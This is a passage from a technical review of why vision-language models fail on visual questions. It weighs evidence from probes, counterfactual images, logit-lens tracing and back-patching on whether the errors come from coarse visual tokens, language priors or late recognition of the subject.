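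Coarse visual tokens could make the probe mistake missing evidence for unused evidence. Suppose the tokens on a distant grey van carry only "dull, neutral colour", which can't separate grey from black or brown, and the model answers "black". This is a resolution error, because the tokens don't determine the right answer. But the probe may still count them as evidence for grey, because grey outranks eight of the ten other colours. If noise wiped out even the impression of a neutral colour, the probe would correctly detect nothing.

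Here are made-up numbers that reproduce LLaVA's results:

| | Errors | Probe detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence really missing | 400 | 120 |
| Evidence present | 600 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 156 |
| The same 1,000 errors with noise added | 1,000 | 693 |

The formula again attributes at least 77.5% of errors to unused evidence, but the true share is 60%. The estimate is too high because the probe detects only 30% of the cases with missing evidence, whereas the rate estimated from the noisy images is at least 69.3%.

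We don't know how often this happens in practice. A stricter probe would test whether the tokens favour the right value over the wrong answer the model gave. For the van, "grey" would have to rank above "black", not just above "pink" and "purple".

### Small objects

Small objects are where the resolution account predicts the most missing evidence, but the study doesn't separate them. Its filters remove ambiguous objects, not small ones, and it doesn't break down the results by size. A high overall share could therefore hide a very different result for small objects. If 10% of the errors involved small objects and only 30% of those were unused evidence, a share of 90% among the rest would still give:

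0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 90% = 84%

The attributes in the study are also fairly coarse and need less detail than small text does.

### Boosting attention to the object

If a model has encoded the evidence, increasing its attention to the right tokens should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the match score between every question token and every visual token in the object's box, in all heads and layers. This multiplies the attention on the box, relative to everything else, by e² ≈ 7.4. A head that had put 10% of its attention on the box would now put about 45% there.

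The boost corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. If these rates hold for LLaVA, which got 39.2% of the questions wrong, the boost would lower its error rate to about 33%.

The gap between 25.2% and 12% suggests that the probe detects something relevant to the answer. However, errors with detected evidence may involve larger and clearer objects, which could be easier to correct for other reasons. The 12% may arise because the probe missed evidence that was there, or because the boost changed answers more or less at random and sometimes hit the right option. Boosting attention to a random region of the same size would help distinguish these two explanations.

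About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained after the boost. Some may be false positives from the probe, like the grey van. In others, the evidence may be present but the model may fail to use it for some reason other than too little attention. The attention probe showed that attention was already mostly on the right object, so we shouldn't expect more of it to correct every readout failure. The boost is also crude, since it disturbs heads that do unrelated work.

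If the 25.2% rate applies to LLaVA, about 21% of its errors (0.844 × 25.2%) both contain detected evidence and respond to the boost. For the remaining errors in the 84.4%, only the probe results suggest that the model had evidence it didn't use.

### Asking the model more questions

Vo and colleagues sort errors by asking the model further questions instead of using a probe. They follow its answers down a decision tree, which they call an attribution tree. They test the model on facts about what a picture shows, such as an actor's birthplace or an insect's native range.

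The tree first tests whether the model recognizes the subject. The model has to say yes to the correct name and no to the names of three others of the same kind, such as other insects. A model that answered at random would pass with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If the model passes but gets the original question wrong, it gets the question again with the name included, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

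They ran the tree on four models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and two datasets. One covers plants and animals from iNaturalist, and the other, PopVQA, covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The table shows the range across the models, as shares of all questions, including those answered correctly:

| Outcome | iNaturalist | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the recognition test | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
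| Recognizes the subject, right only when the question names it | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognizes the subject, wrong even when the question names it | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Right answer to the original question, best model | 20.8% (Llama) | 34.9% (Gemma) |

To convert these figures to shares of errors, we have to exclude the correct answers from the total. On PopVQA, Gemma got 65.1% of the questions wrong. On about 37% of all questions, or roughly 57% of its errors, it recognized the subject but still answered wrong when given the subject's name. In these cases the model probably lacks the fact.

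The second row is the closest match for unused evidence. The model can confirm who or what is in the picture and can give the fact when it has the name, but it doesn't connect the two. One proposed reason, discussed in a later section, is that it recognizes the subject too late. But confirming a name takes less detail than producing it. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the recognition test for a subject and still represent that subject too coarsely to answer the question.

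The first row mixes several causes. A model may fail the recognition test because its tokens are too coarse, because it doesn't use the detail they hold, or because it never learned the name. The tree has a separate category for poor visual evidence, but the researchers created those cases by degrading clear images until the model stopped recognizing the subject. They also chose how many to create, so the category's size doesn't measure how often coarse evidence causes errors in normal use.

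### Labelling written answers

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified models' errors based on what the models wrote. Their benchmark has 1,116 questions about experimental data in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The best of the 28 models they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9% right.

Two AI models assigned causes to 19,595 wrong answers, using the question, the reference solution and the text of the response. Experts then reviewed every label. Each error got one main cause, and the median shares across the models were:

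| Main cause | Median share of errors |
|---|---|
| Limited visual precision, such as misreading a value from a curve | 33.4% |
| Prior knowledge overriding what the image shows | 21.5% |
| Inconsistent reasoning | about 20% |
| Conclusions that go beyond the data | about 19% |

(The last two medians are arithmetic from the shares for the individual models.)

These labels describe the mistake in the response but can't show where in the model it arose. A misread peak may come from coarse visual tokens, or from a language model that fails to turn precise tokens into a number. Prior override is just as hard to establish from a written answer, since the model may have relied on its prior only because the tokens were too coarse.

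Two other results from the same work hint at the cause. When eleven of the models could use tools, analysing the image with code accounted for 263 of the 706 corrections that Han and colleagues traced to particular uses of tools. Code can measure a curve directly as well as enlarge it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. In a second set of answers, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 56 of the 639 questions with labelled errors. Some of these may be lucky guesses, and others may reflect weak evidence that produces the right answer only on some attempts.

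### Why the figures differ

The three studies seem to disagree about how often models fail to use what they see, but they count different things:

| | Veikherman and colleagues | Vo and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Colour, material or shape of a named object | Facts about the subject of a picture | Reading and interpreting experimental data |
| Answer format | One of 5 to 15 listed options | Open answer | Options, short answers and numbers |
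| Basis for sorting errors | Probe on internal states | Model's answers to further questions | Written response |
| Closest category to unused evidence | Probe detects object and attribute | Right once the question names the subject | Prior override |
| Shares of | Errors | All questions | Labelled errors |

The type of question determines which failures are possible. Missing knowledge is the most common cause of error in the second study but never appears in the first, because questions such as what colour a car is don't require obscure facts. Vo and colleagues also removed every question that any of their models could answer from a blank image. This probably removed many questions about easy facts, which would make missing knowledge look more common than it is among everyday questions.

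The answer format changes how much detail the visual tokens must hold. Choosing one of 11 colours takes log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits, whereas reading a three-digit value from an axis takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. The same tokens may be detailed enough to identify a curve's colour but too coarse to give the height of its peak. Object size has a similar effect, but none of the three studies breaks down its error shares by object size.

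The same error can correctly get different labels under different definitions of failure. When a model calls the grey van black, the error could count as unused evidence in the first study, because the probe detects "grey". Someone labelling the written answer would more likely call it a lack of visual precision.

For these reasons, the 84.4% for LLaVA can't serve as an estimate for reading street signs or medical scans. Shares can mislead even when the questions stay the same and only the model changes. On the benchmark of Han and colleagues, prior override made up 18.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors and 22.9% of the newer Gemini 4 Argon's. These shares work out to about 111 and 115 errors, so the number hardly changed. Prior override's share rose because visual precision errors fell from about 218 to 94, which made the total smaller.

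## Does a language prior override what the model has encoded?

If a model calls a blue banana yellow, its language prior overrode what it had encoded only if it would have said "yellow" without the image and its visual tokens carried enough detail to determine "blue". The first condition is fairly easy to check, but the second is much harder to show.

### Testing models with counterfactual images

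An ordinary photograph and the language prior usually favour the same answer, so a model could ignore the photograph and still be right. With a counterfactual image, they favour different answers. For example, researchers add a fifth leg to an image of a puma and ask how many legs the animal has. The prior favours "four", but the image shows five.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* applied this test to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on the unaltered pictures. They did far worse on the altered ones:

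| Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra leg on an animal | 2.12% |
| Changed car or shoe logo | 6.13% |
| Star or stripe added to or removed from a flag | 9.25% |
| Chess or xiangqi piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Row or column added to or removed from a game board | 2.26% |

The average was 17.05% including two further tasks, on optical illusions and patterned grids. About 76% of all answers matched the usual fact or pattern. GPT-5, a later model, averaged 30.72% but scored only 4.76% on the animals.

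Familiarity contributes to these errors. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered average accuracy to 12.56%. Removing the background instead raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of expected wrong answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, offsetting roughly half of that drop.

An experiment with o4-mini shows this more clearly. The model received labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, plus a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. If the prior had merely been overriding a correct count, weakening it should have produced many more correct answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but three quarters of the test animals had five legs, like one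 of the examples, so guessing "five" would often have been right.

### A probe and a control without a prior

The same work also trained probes on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, to distinguish four legs from five. For comparison, it used pictures of four or five rectangles, which have no usual number:

| | Whole animals | Pictures cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
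| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100% |
| Model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The model answered "4" for 99.43% of the animals with five legs, although the probe usually detected all five. *Vision Language Models are Biased* concludes that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorized knowledge.

This is good evidence of a readout failure, but the prior doesn't explain all the errors. The model got about a third of the rectangle pictures wrong, where it had no usual number to default to. Cropping to the legs reduced the share of five-legged animals the model called four-legged to 78.30%, but its overall accuracy fell. The model probably counts badly in general, and the prior makes it give one particular wrong number.

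Low resolution doesn't seem to explain most of the errors in the commercial models either. Accuracy barely changed when the longer side of the test images increased from 384 to 768 to 1,152 pixels, a ninefold increase in pixel count overall. Small details may be an exception. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos, and the car logos usually filled much less of the picture.

### Measuring each model's own prior

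Counterfactual benchmarks usually assume that every model has the same prior. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between models was below 80%. Models could also correctly answer more than 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks without an image, sometimes by luck and sometimes because they already favoured the "unusual" answer.

One study used 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. Each model first answered every question without the image. The study discarded the questions that the model got right and measured how often it kept its original answer to the rest after receiving the image. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the open models, it ranged from 30% to 72%.

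Ma and colleagues' figures mostly suggest that larger models resist their priors better, although the paper concludes that they don't. Qwen2.5-VL kept its original answer 63.2% of the time at 3B and 37.0% at 72B, and the other families showed broadly similar declines. But on the earlier benchmark's altered animals, logos and other subjects, the 72B version gave the expected wrong answer more often than the 7B version (67.9% against 52.6%). Larger models may both have stronger priors and use images better, so whether size helps could depend on the task.

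Keeping the original answer still doesn't prove override, since the visual tokens may have been too vague to change it.

### Following the image when told to ignore it

A model that always favoured its priors should easily ignore an image when told to. Li and colleagues tested this with 3,049 counterfactual images of unusual surroundings, colours, counts, sizes and weights. They asked each question twice, telling the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it.

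One model, given a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, answered "red" when told to ignore the image and name the main colour of a watermelon's outer shell. This is the reverse failure, in which the image overrides the prior even though the prior gives the requested answer. A blue rind would have been a cleaner test, because red is also the usual colour of watermelon flesh.

The wider results also show models erring towards both the image and the prior. Li and colleagues gave a model credit only if it rated the image's answer higher under the first instruction and the usual answer higher under the second. Six models averaged 14.7%, below the 25% expected from two independent coin flips. They tended to favour the same answer under both instructions, leaning towards the image for colour and size and towards the prior for surroundings, counts and weights.

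The reverse failures count against a simple version of the resolution account. If the image overrides the language prior even when the model is supposed to ignore the image, the visual evidence can't be negligible. But this argument applies mainly to colour and size, and it doesn't show that the visual evidence for an unusual number of legs is equally strong.

Li and colleagues also replaced each image with a sentence stating the same unusual fact. When told to use the evidence, the models favoured the unusual fact 73.9% of the time with text and 45.7% with images. When told to ignore it, they favoured the usual answer about equally often (69.5% with text and 68.9% with images). The gap between text and images therefore arises when the models have to use the evidence.

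This doesn't show where the difficulty arises, because the model can read the number of legs in a sentence but has to count them in an image. Li and colleagues say that access to the visual evidence varies across tasks, rather than the later decision. But the earlier image-reconstruction experiment showed that the tokens can preserve the legs without containing a finished count.

### Tracing "blue" and "yellow" through the layers

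Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied how the image and the language prior compete inside ten models. They used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, each paired with a picture of the same object in its usual colour.

For each altered picture, they applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt in every layer to score the image's colour and the usual colour. They scored six forms of each colour word, including capitalized ones, and kept the highest score for each colour. The crossover is the first layer where the image's colour scores higher than the usual colour and still does in the next layer.

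They then measured how much the model's internal state changed between the two pictures. If h_blue is the state for the blue banana and h_yellow is the state for the yellow one:

encoding strength = length of (h_blue − h_yellow)

They took this measurement three quarters of the way to the crossover, usually before the image's colour took the lead. They then averaged it separately for images where the image's colour led in the final layer and images where the usual colour led, and divided the first average by the second. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the errors came from weaker encoding.

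| Model | Layers passed before crossover | Image colour leads | Usual colour leads | Encoding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 434 | 59 | 1.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 357 | 136 | 1.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 460 | 33 | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 471 | 22 | 1.00 |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 461 | 32 | 1.09 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 281 | 212 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 356 | 137 | 1.02 |
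| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 411 | 82 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 437 | 56 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 454 | 39 | 0.96 |

Most ratios are close to 1. Encoding was significantly weaker in failures only for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it was significantly stronger in failures for three other models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the unusual colour just as well when they favour the usual one.

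They also compared the seven smaller models. How often the image's colour won had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the final-layer gap between the two scores, but only 0.198 with encoding strength. They take this as evidence that the later competition between image and prior decides the answer.

### How much do these comparisons prove?

The correlation of 0.847 is unsurprising because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count a success when the image's colour has the higher final score, so the success rate is the share of images with a positive gap. Suppose the gaps within each model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. An average gap of 1 then gives a success rate of about 63%, and an average gap of 5 gives about 95%. A strong correlation follows almost automatically, so it isn't evidence of what produced the gap.

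The correlation of 0.198 is also weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.65 to 0.83. The models use different numerical scales, so their distances can't be compared directly. The average distance was 3.80 in LLaVA-NeXT and 178.60 in DeepSeek-Janus, but this doesn't mean that DeepSeek-Janus encoded colour 47 times as strongly.

Comparing images within one model avoids the problem of scale, but distance is still a crude measure of colour encoding. It includes every difference between the states. Suppose one number in the state represents colour and another represents changes in texture caused by editing the image:

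| | Colour difference | Texture difference | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image colour wins | 4 | 30 | √(4² + 30²) ≈ 30.3 |
| Usual colour wins | 1 | 30 | √(1² + 30²) ≈ 30.0 |

The ratio of the distances is 1.01, even though the colour evidence is four times as strong in the first case.

Probes provide better evidence of what the models have encoded. In each of the seven smaller models, probes a tenth of the way through the layers separated the visual attribute with an AUROC of at least 0.86, which rose to about 0.99 or higher by the middle. The early-layer probes were about equally confident whether the model went on to answer with the image's colour or the usual colour. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, their average confidence was 0.653 when the answer matched the image and 0.650 when it didn't. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels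 would better exclude correlated features.

The 212 failures counted for InternVL2 may also include pictures that the model went on to describe correctly. Its final scores favoured the image's colour on only 57% of the pictures, but the same work reports 83.6% visual accuracy for the model on 293 of them before any intervention. One possible reason for the gap is that the model might begin its answer with "The", so the colour words ranked far down the list of next words.

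Even if we accept the result, it covers plain colours on large objects, so we can infer little from it about a small label or a distant road sign.

### When weak evidence meets a strong prior

Image evidence can count toward an answer and still be too weak to outweigh a prior. Working with odds shows how this differs from the prior overriding the evidence.

Suppose the model's prior odds are 50 to 1 in favour of yellow. The visual tokens are 10 times as likely to arise from a blue banana as from a yellow one, so they provide evidence of 10 to 1 for blue. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the odds:

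odds of blue to yellow = (1 ÷ 50) × 10 = 1 ÷ 5

Yellow still wins by 5 to 1. The model has used all the evidence it received, and no readout fault is needed. If the tokens instead provided evidence of 1,000 to 1 for blue:

odds of blue to yellow = (1 ÷ 50) × 1,000 = 20

Blue should now win by 20 to 1. If the model still answers "yellow", it has given the image too little weight.

Language priors could also explain encoding ratios near 1. Suppose every picture provides evidence of 10 to 1 for an unusual colour. That evidence would not outweigh a prior of 50 to 1 against the colour for a banana, but it would outweigh a prior of 3 to 1 against it for another object. Encoding strength would be the same for right and wrong answers, and the prior alone would determine whether the model answered correctly. A ratio near 1 therefore shows that the two groups had similar evidence, but not that the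 evidence was strong enough to overcome the prior.

I think weak evidence is the less likely explanation for large, plainly coloured objects, because the probes distinguish the attribute so well by the middle layers. It's much more plausible for small or subtle details.

Ma and colleagues provide a way to measure the combined effect. They calculate the log-odds of the right answer with the image and subtract the log-odds without it:

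visual information gain = ln(odds with image) − ln(odds without image)

A gain of 2.3 corresponds to evidence of 10 to 1, and a gain of 6.9 to evidence of 1,000 to 1. The median gain was 2.27 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 9.87 in the 72B version, or about 10 to 1 and 19,000 to 1. The median doesn't show how many questions had low gains. In some model families, the share of such questions stayed the same or grew with model size, while more questions had very high gains.

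The gain also measures only evidence that affects the answer. A small gain could come from vague visual tokens or from later layers that underuse clear ones. A training experiment suggests that the later layers matter at least somewhat. After Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences about rare but real situations, without images, the share of answers that stayed with the prior fell from 42.67% to 35.09%, and the average gain rose from 10.64 to 18.84.

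If the training had only weakened the prior, the gain should have stayed the same, because the calculation subtracts the model's answer without the image. The training used only text, so the vision encoder had no images to learn from. The training therefore probably changed how the language model used the image, although a general increase in confidence could also have raised the gain.

### Sharpening and degrading the image

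Changing the quality of the image can help distinguish weak evidence from override, but researchers need to know how much evidence each version provides. One way to find out is to edit the same shade of blue onto an object with no usual colour, such as a mug, at the same size and sharpness. They could then compare the banana results with what correct weighting would predict. In this made-up example, the prior is again 50 to 1 for yellow, and the override case gives the image's log-odds only half their proper weight:

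| Image | Evidence for blue | Correct weighting | Half weight on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 2 to 1 | Yellow by 25 to 1 | Yellow by about 35 to 1 |
| Original | 10 to 1 | Yellow by 5 to 1 | Yellow by about 16 to 1 |
| Sharp | 1,000 to 1 | Blue by 20 to 1 | Yellow by about 1.6 to 1 |

The sharp image distinguishes the two cases. But with evidence of more than 2,500 to 1 for blue, the model would answer blue even if it gave that evidence half the weight it should. So a sharper image correcting the answer doesn't by itself prove that the model weighted the evidence in the original image correctly.

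Nooralahzadeh and colleagues claim that higher resolution would only strengthen the encoding and wouldn't address the bottleneck. They didn't test this, and the half-weight example shows it needn't be true.

### Do models weigh images and text correctly?

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tested how models combine images with text, blurring the images to vary the strength of the visual evidence. The text was a false document supplied with the question, not the model's own language prior. In one kind of question, the image shows one animal and the document names another.

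They compared the models with an ideal observer, which adds independent pieces of evidence. They measured the log-odds between the two answers with the image alone, the document alone, both, and neither, using a blank grey image whenever they needed to remove the picture. After subtracting the log-odds with neither source, they fitted separate weights for image and text, as in the weighted sum described earlier. An ideal observer would have weights of 1 for both. The four models had these weights:

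| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

Suppose the image alone favours its answer by 4 and the document alone favours the false answer by 3.5. An ideal observer would choose the image's answer, because 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. With the smallest LLaVA model's weights, the result is:

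0.59 × 4 − 0.78 × 3.5 = −0.37

The model follows the false document, even though its separate responses contained stronger evidence for the image. InternVL3 instead tends to give the image relatively more weight. So whether text overrides an image depends partly on the model, not only on the quality of the picture.

False documents lowered accuracy considerably even when the images were clear. Going by the reported changes, InternVL3's accuracy fell from about 73% with the image alone to 54% with a false document added, and the smallest LLaVA model's fell from about 68% to 24%. For many of the questions the models then got wrong, the image alone had evidently provided enough evidence for the right answer.

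Blurring the image made the text more influential. With one correct document and 20 false ones, InternVL3 answered 48.7% of questions correctly when the image was clear. The reported interaction between blur and false documents implies that accuracy fell to roughly 10% under heavy blur. The documents hadn't changed, so the weaker image evidence must have caused the drop. That fits the odds example, although an ideal observer would also rely more on text when it can't make out the picture.

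These weights can't reveal every readout failure, because Basavaraj and Chandel measure image evidence by how the image changes the model's answer. If later layers don't use half of the encoded evidence, with or without a document, the image-only measurement will already be too low, and the weights could still look ideal.

A model can also follow the document for reasons other than a preference for text. The researchers matched 816 pairs of questions in which the image and document swapped answers. If one picture showed a cat and its document named a dog, the other showed a dog and its document named a cat. Each model gave the same answer to both questions in 28% to 41% of the pairs, so it followed the image once and the document once. The model might prefer one of the two concepts, which would be closer to a language prior than trust in the document is, or it might find one of them easier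 to recognize.

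## Why would later layers fail to use evidence that no prior contradicts?

Two lines drawn at random have no usual number of crossings, so a model has no familiar fact to rely on when it counts them. Yet Phi-3.5 counted crossings no better than chance, while a probe on its visual tokens was almost always right. A conflict with a language prior can't easily explain errors like these.

Researchers have tested several other explanations. The language model may recognize the subject of a picture too late to recall facts about it. It may be bad at comparing things it has no words for. The form of the question may bias it towards one answer. Or its training may never have taught it to use the feature the question depends on.

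### Recognizing the subject too late

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, asked models the same factual questions in two ways. A model either saw a picture of Robin Williams and had to say who the subject's spouse was, or it got the question with his name in it. They kept only subjects that the model had correctly named from the picture:

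| Model | Subjects named | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

In the LLaVA models, the image comes before the question, so the visual tokens are the same whether the question is about the actor's name or his spouse's. If the model can name him, the tokens held enough detail to identify him. The models also contained many of the facts they failed to give. When asked for a subject's spouse, parent or child, they often gave the subject's name instead, as if they had identified the subject but not gone on to retrieve the relative's name.

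The proposed reason is that text-only language models seem to look up facts in their early layers. Besides attention, each layer has a small network called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. When a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early MLPs at those words add related facts, such as the country it is in. If the question uses a photograph instead of the name, and the model recognizes the glacier only halfway through its layers, the early MLPs have already run and the later ones may not hold the same facts.

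To find out when recognition happens, Cohen and colleagues replaced the visual tokens' states partway through a run with states from a picture of a different subject. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, a replacement at layer 14 made the model name the new subject every time, even though the question's tokens had been able to attend to the original image for more than a dozen layers. The model usually named the original subject only when the replacement came at about layer 20 or later. So the information that determines the name seems to leave the visual tokens mainly in the middle layers.

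In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found that the timing differs between models. They trained probes to tell from the question's words which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The probes did poorly in the early layers of three LLaVA models and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones, but they did well in every layer of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions for each kind of object, so the wording could have given some answers away, but that would have helped the probes on LLaVA's early layers too.

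The models that recognized objects early also lost less accuracy when a picture replaced the name. Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, again only about subjects that the model had identified, and 11 did worse with the picture. The table shows six of them, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first:

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
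|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

For the LLaVA, Pixtral and Qwen models, the "name" columns come from the text-only model each was built on. Some of the gap could therefore come from facts the model forgot while training on images. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model both versions of the question. With 1,000 questions, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance.

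If late recognition is the problem, written reasoning should help, because once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through the early layers like any other text. Both Pixtral models closed their gaps when they reasoned in writing. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, as much as Pixtral-Large, although it supposedly recognizes objects early and had almost no gap to close. Reasoning must therefore also help with pictures for some other reason.

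Another result fits the explanation less well. Cohen and colleagues looked separately at the subjects that the LLaVA-MORE models could still name when the visual tokens were frozen as they were at one of the first five layers. Because the models could identify these subjects early, using a picture should have lowered accuracy less for them than for the other subjects. It lowered accuracy slightly more, by 18 points in both models, compared with 15 and 17 points for the others. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the subject's identity was in the visual tokens early but didn't reach the question's words until the middle layers.

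The comparison is slightly biased against the explanation, because the models were also more accurate when given the names of the subjects they recognized early, so their accuracy on those subjects could drop further. As a share of the accuracy with the name, the loss was 41% and 44% for the early subjects and 45% and 50% for the late ones. This difference is in the expected direction but small.

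### Moving late states back to earlier layers

If recognition comes too late, making its result available to the early layers should help. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced a test of this kind, called back-patching, for text-only models. Those models have a similar problem with questions such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of transistors?", because they must identify the inventor before they can recall his mother.

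Back-patching takes two runs of the model on the same picture and question. In the first, the researcher saves the visual tokens' states from a later layer, say layer 16. In the second, the researcher inserts those states at an earlier layer, say layer 11, and the model continues from there.

Back-patching helps decide between the two accounts because the states it inserts come from the same model and the same picture, so they add no detail. When it corrects an answer, this suggests that the visual tokens already held the information needed to answer correctly. But the tokens also pass through some layers twice, so extra processing could explain part of any gain.

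Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, applied this method to Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They built five tasks, each with matching image and text versions: counting objects, simple arithmetic, naming an object's colour from its position, recalling facts, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, each model got either a picture of the objects or a list of their names.

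The researchers identified the attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered most for the picture version and for the list version. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of these components. But the components that processed the question or produced the answer worked about as well when swapped between versions. Swapping the components that processed the picture or the list hurt performance much more. The visual tokens came to resemble the matching text only in the later layers, when little processing remained.

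Back-patching closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the image and text versions:

share of gap closed = (accuracy after back-patching − accuracy with image) ÷ (accuracy with text − accuracy with image)

If a model scored 90% with text and 60% with images, closing a third of the gap would bring it to 70%. Either something else would explain the remaining 20 points, or a better way of moving the states would close more of the gap.

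Venhoff and colleagues had less success with back-patching. For each of three LLaVA models, they chose 100 questions that the text-only model answered correctly and the vision-language model got wrong. Back-patching corrected 13% of these errors on average. Copying the early MLP outputs for the subject's name from the text-only model into the vision-language model corrected 35%. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, more than back-patching.

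The 35% result shows that the LLaVA models can use these facts once they have them. It's weaker evidence that they lacked the facts because recognition came late, since the copied outputs may already contain the answer. The researchers also chose the insertion position by estimating which one would most favour the text-only model's answer, which was always correct in this sample.

Late recognition probably contributes to errors in LLaVA models, and it could explain why models tested by Vo and colleagues got some questions right only when the question named the subject. But it applies mainly to questions that need a further step after recognition. It can't explain why a model fails to identify which of two drawings matches a third.

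### Comparing things that have no name

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models compare things by naming them and then comparing the names. A model can match a bicycle's pedal across two photographs by labelling both points "pedal". The joint between two tubes of the frame has no common name, so the model would have to compare the two points visually or rely on a rough description.

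In their tests, the model sees a marked item in one image and picks its match from four in another. Some items have names, such as pedals, stars and famous faces. Others don't, such as random squiggles and computer-generated faces. As a check on the visual tokens, Shahgir and colleagues also measured how similar the marked item's tokens were to those of each option and picked the most similar. This needs no training, unlike an ordinary probe, though they report the best layer. Guessing gives 25%, and these are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

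| Items | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Most similar tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on objects, named | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points on objects, unnamed | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Famous faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The tokens separate the unnamed items less well, so some of these errors may come from coarse or similar tokens. But for squiggles, the model's best score is 29 points below that of a simple comparison of its own tokens, while for common shapes there is no gap. For faces, the gap is about 8 points whether or not the model recognizes the person, so names seem to make little difference there, at least in this model. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the gap was 20 points for famous faces and 30 for unknown ones.

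The squiggles also show that relying on words can do harm, since reasoning in writing lowered the score by 19 points. In one example, the 2B version described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and then chose an option it described the same way, but such a description can fit several squiggles or none.

If missing names cause the errors, supplying names should fix some of them. Shahgir and colleagues taught two small models a name for each of ten squiggles, using only tasks with a single image so that the models got no practice at comparing images. They tried random strings, people's names and the names of ordinary objects:

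| Model | Before | Random strings | People's names | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

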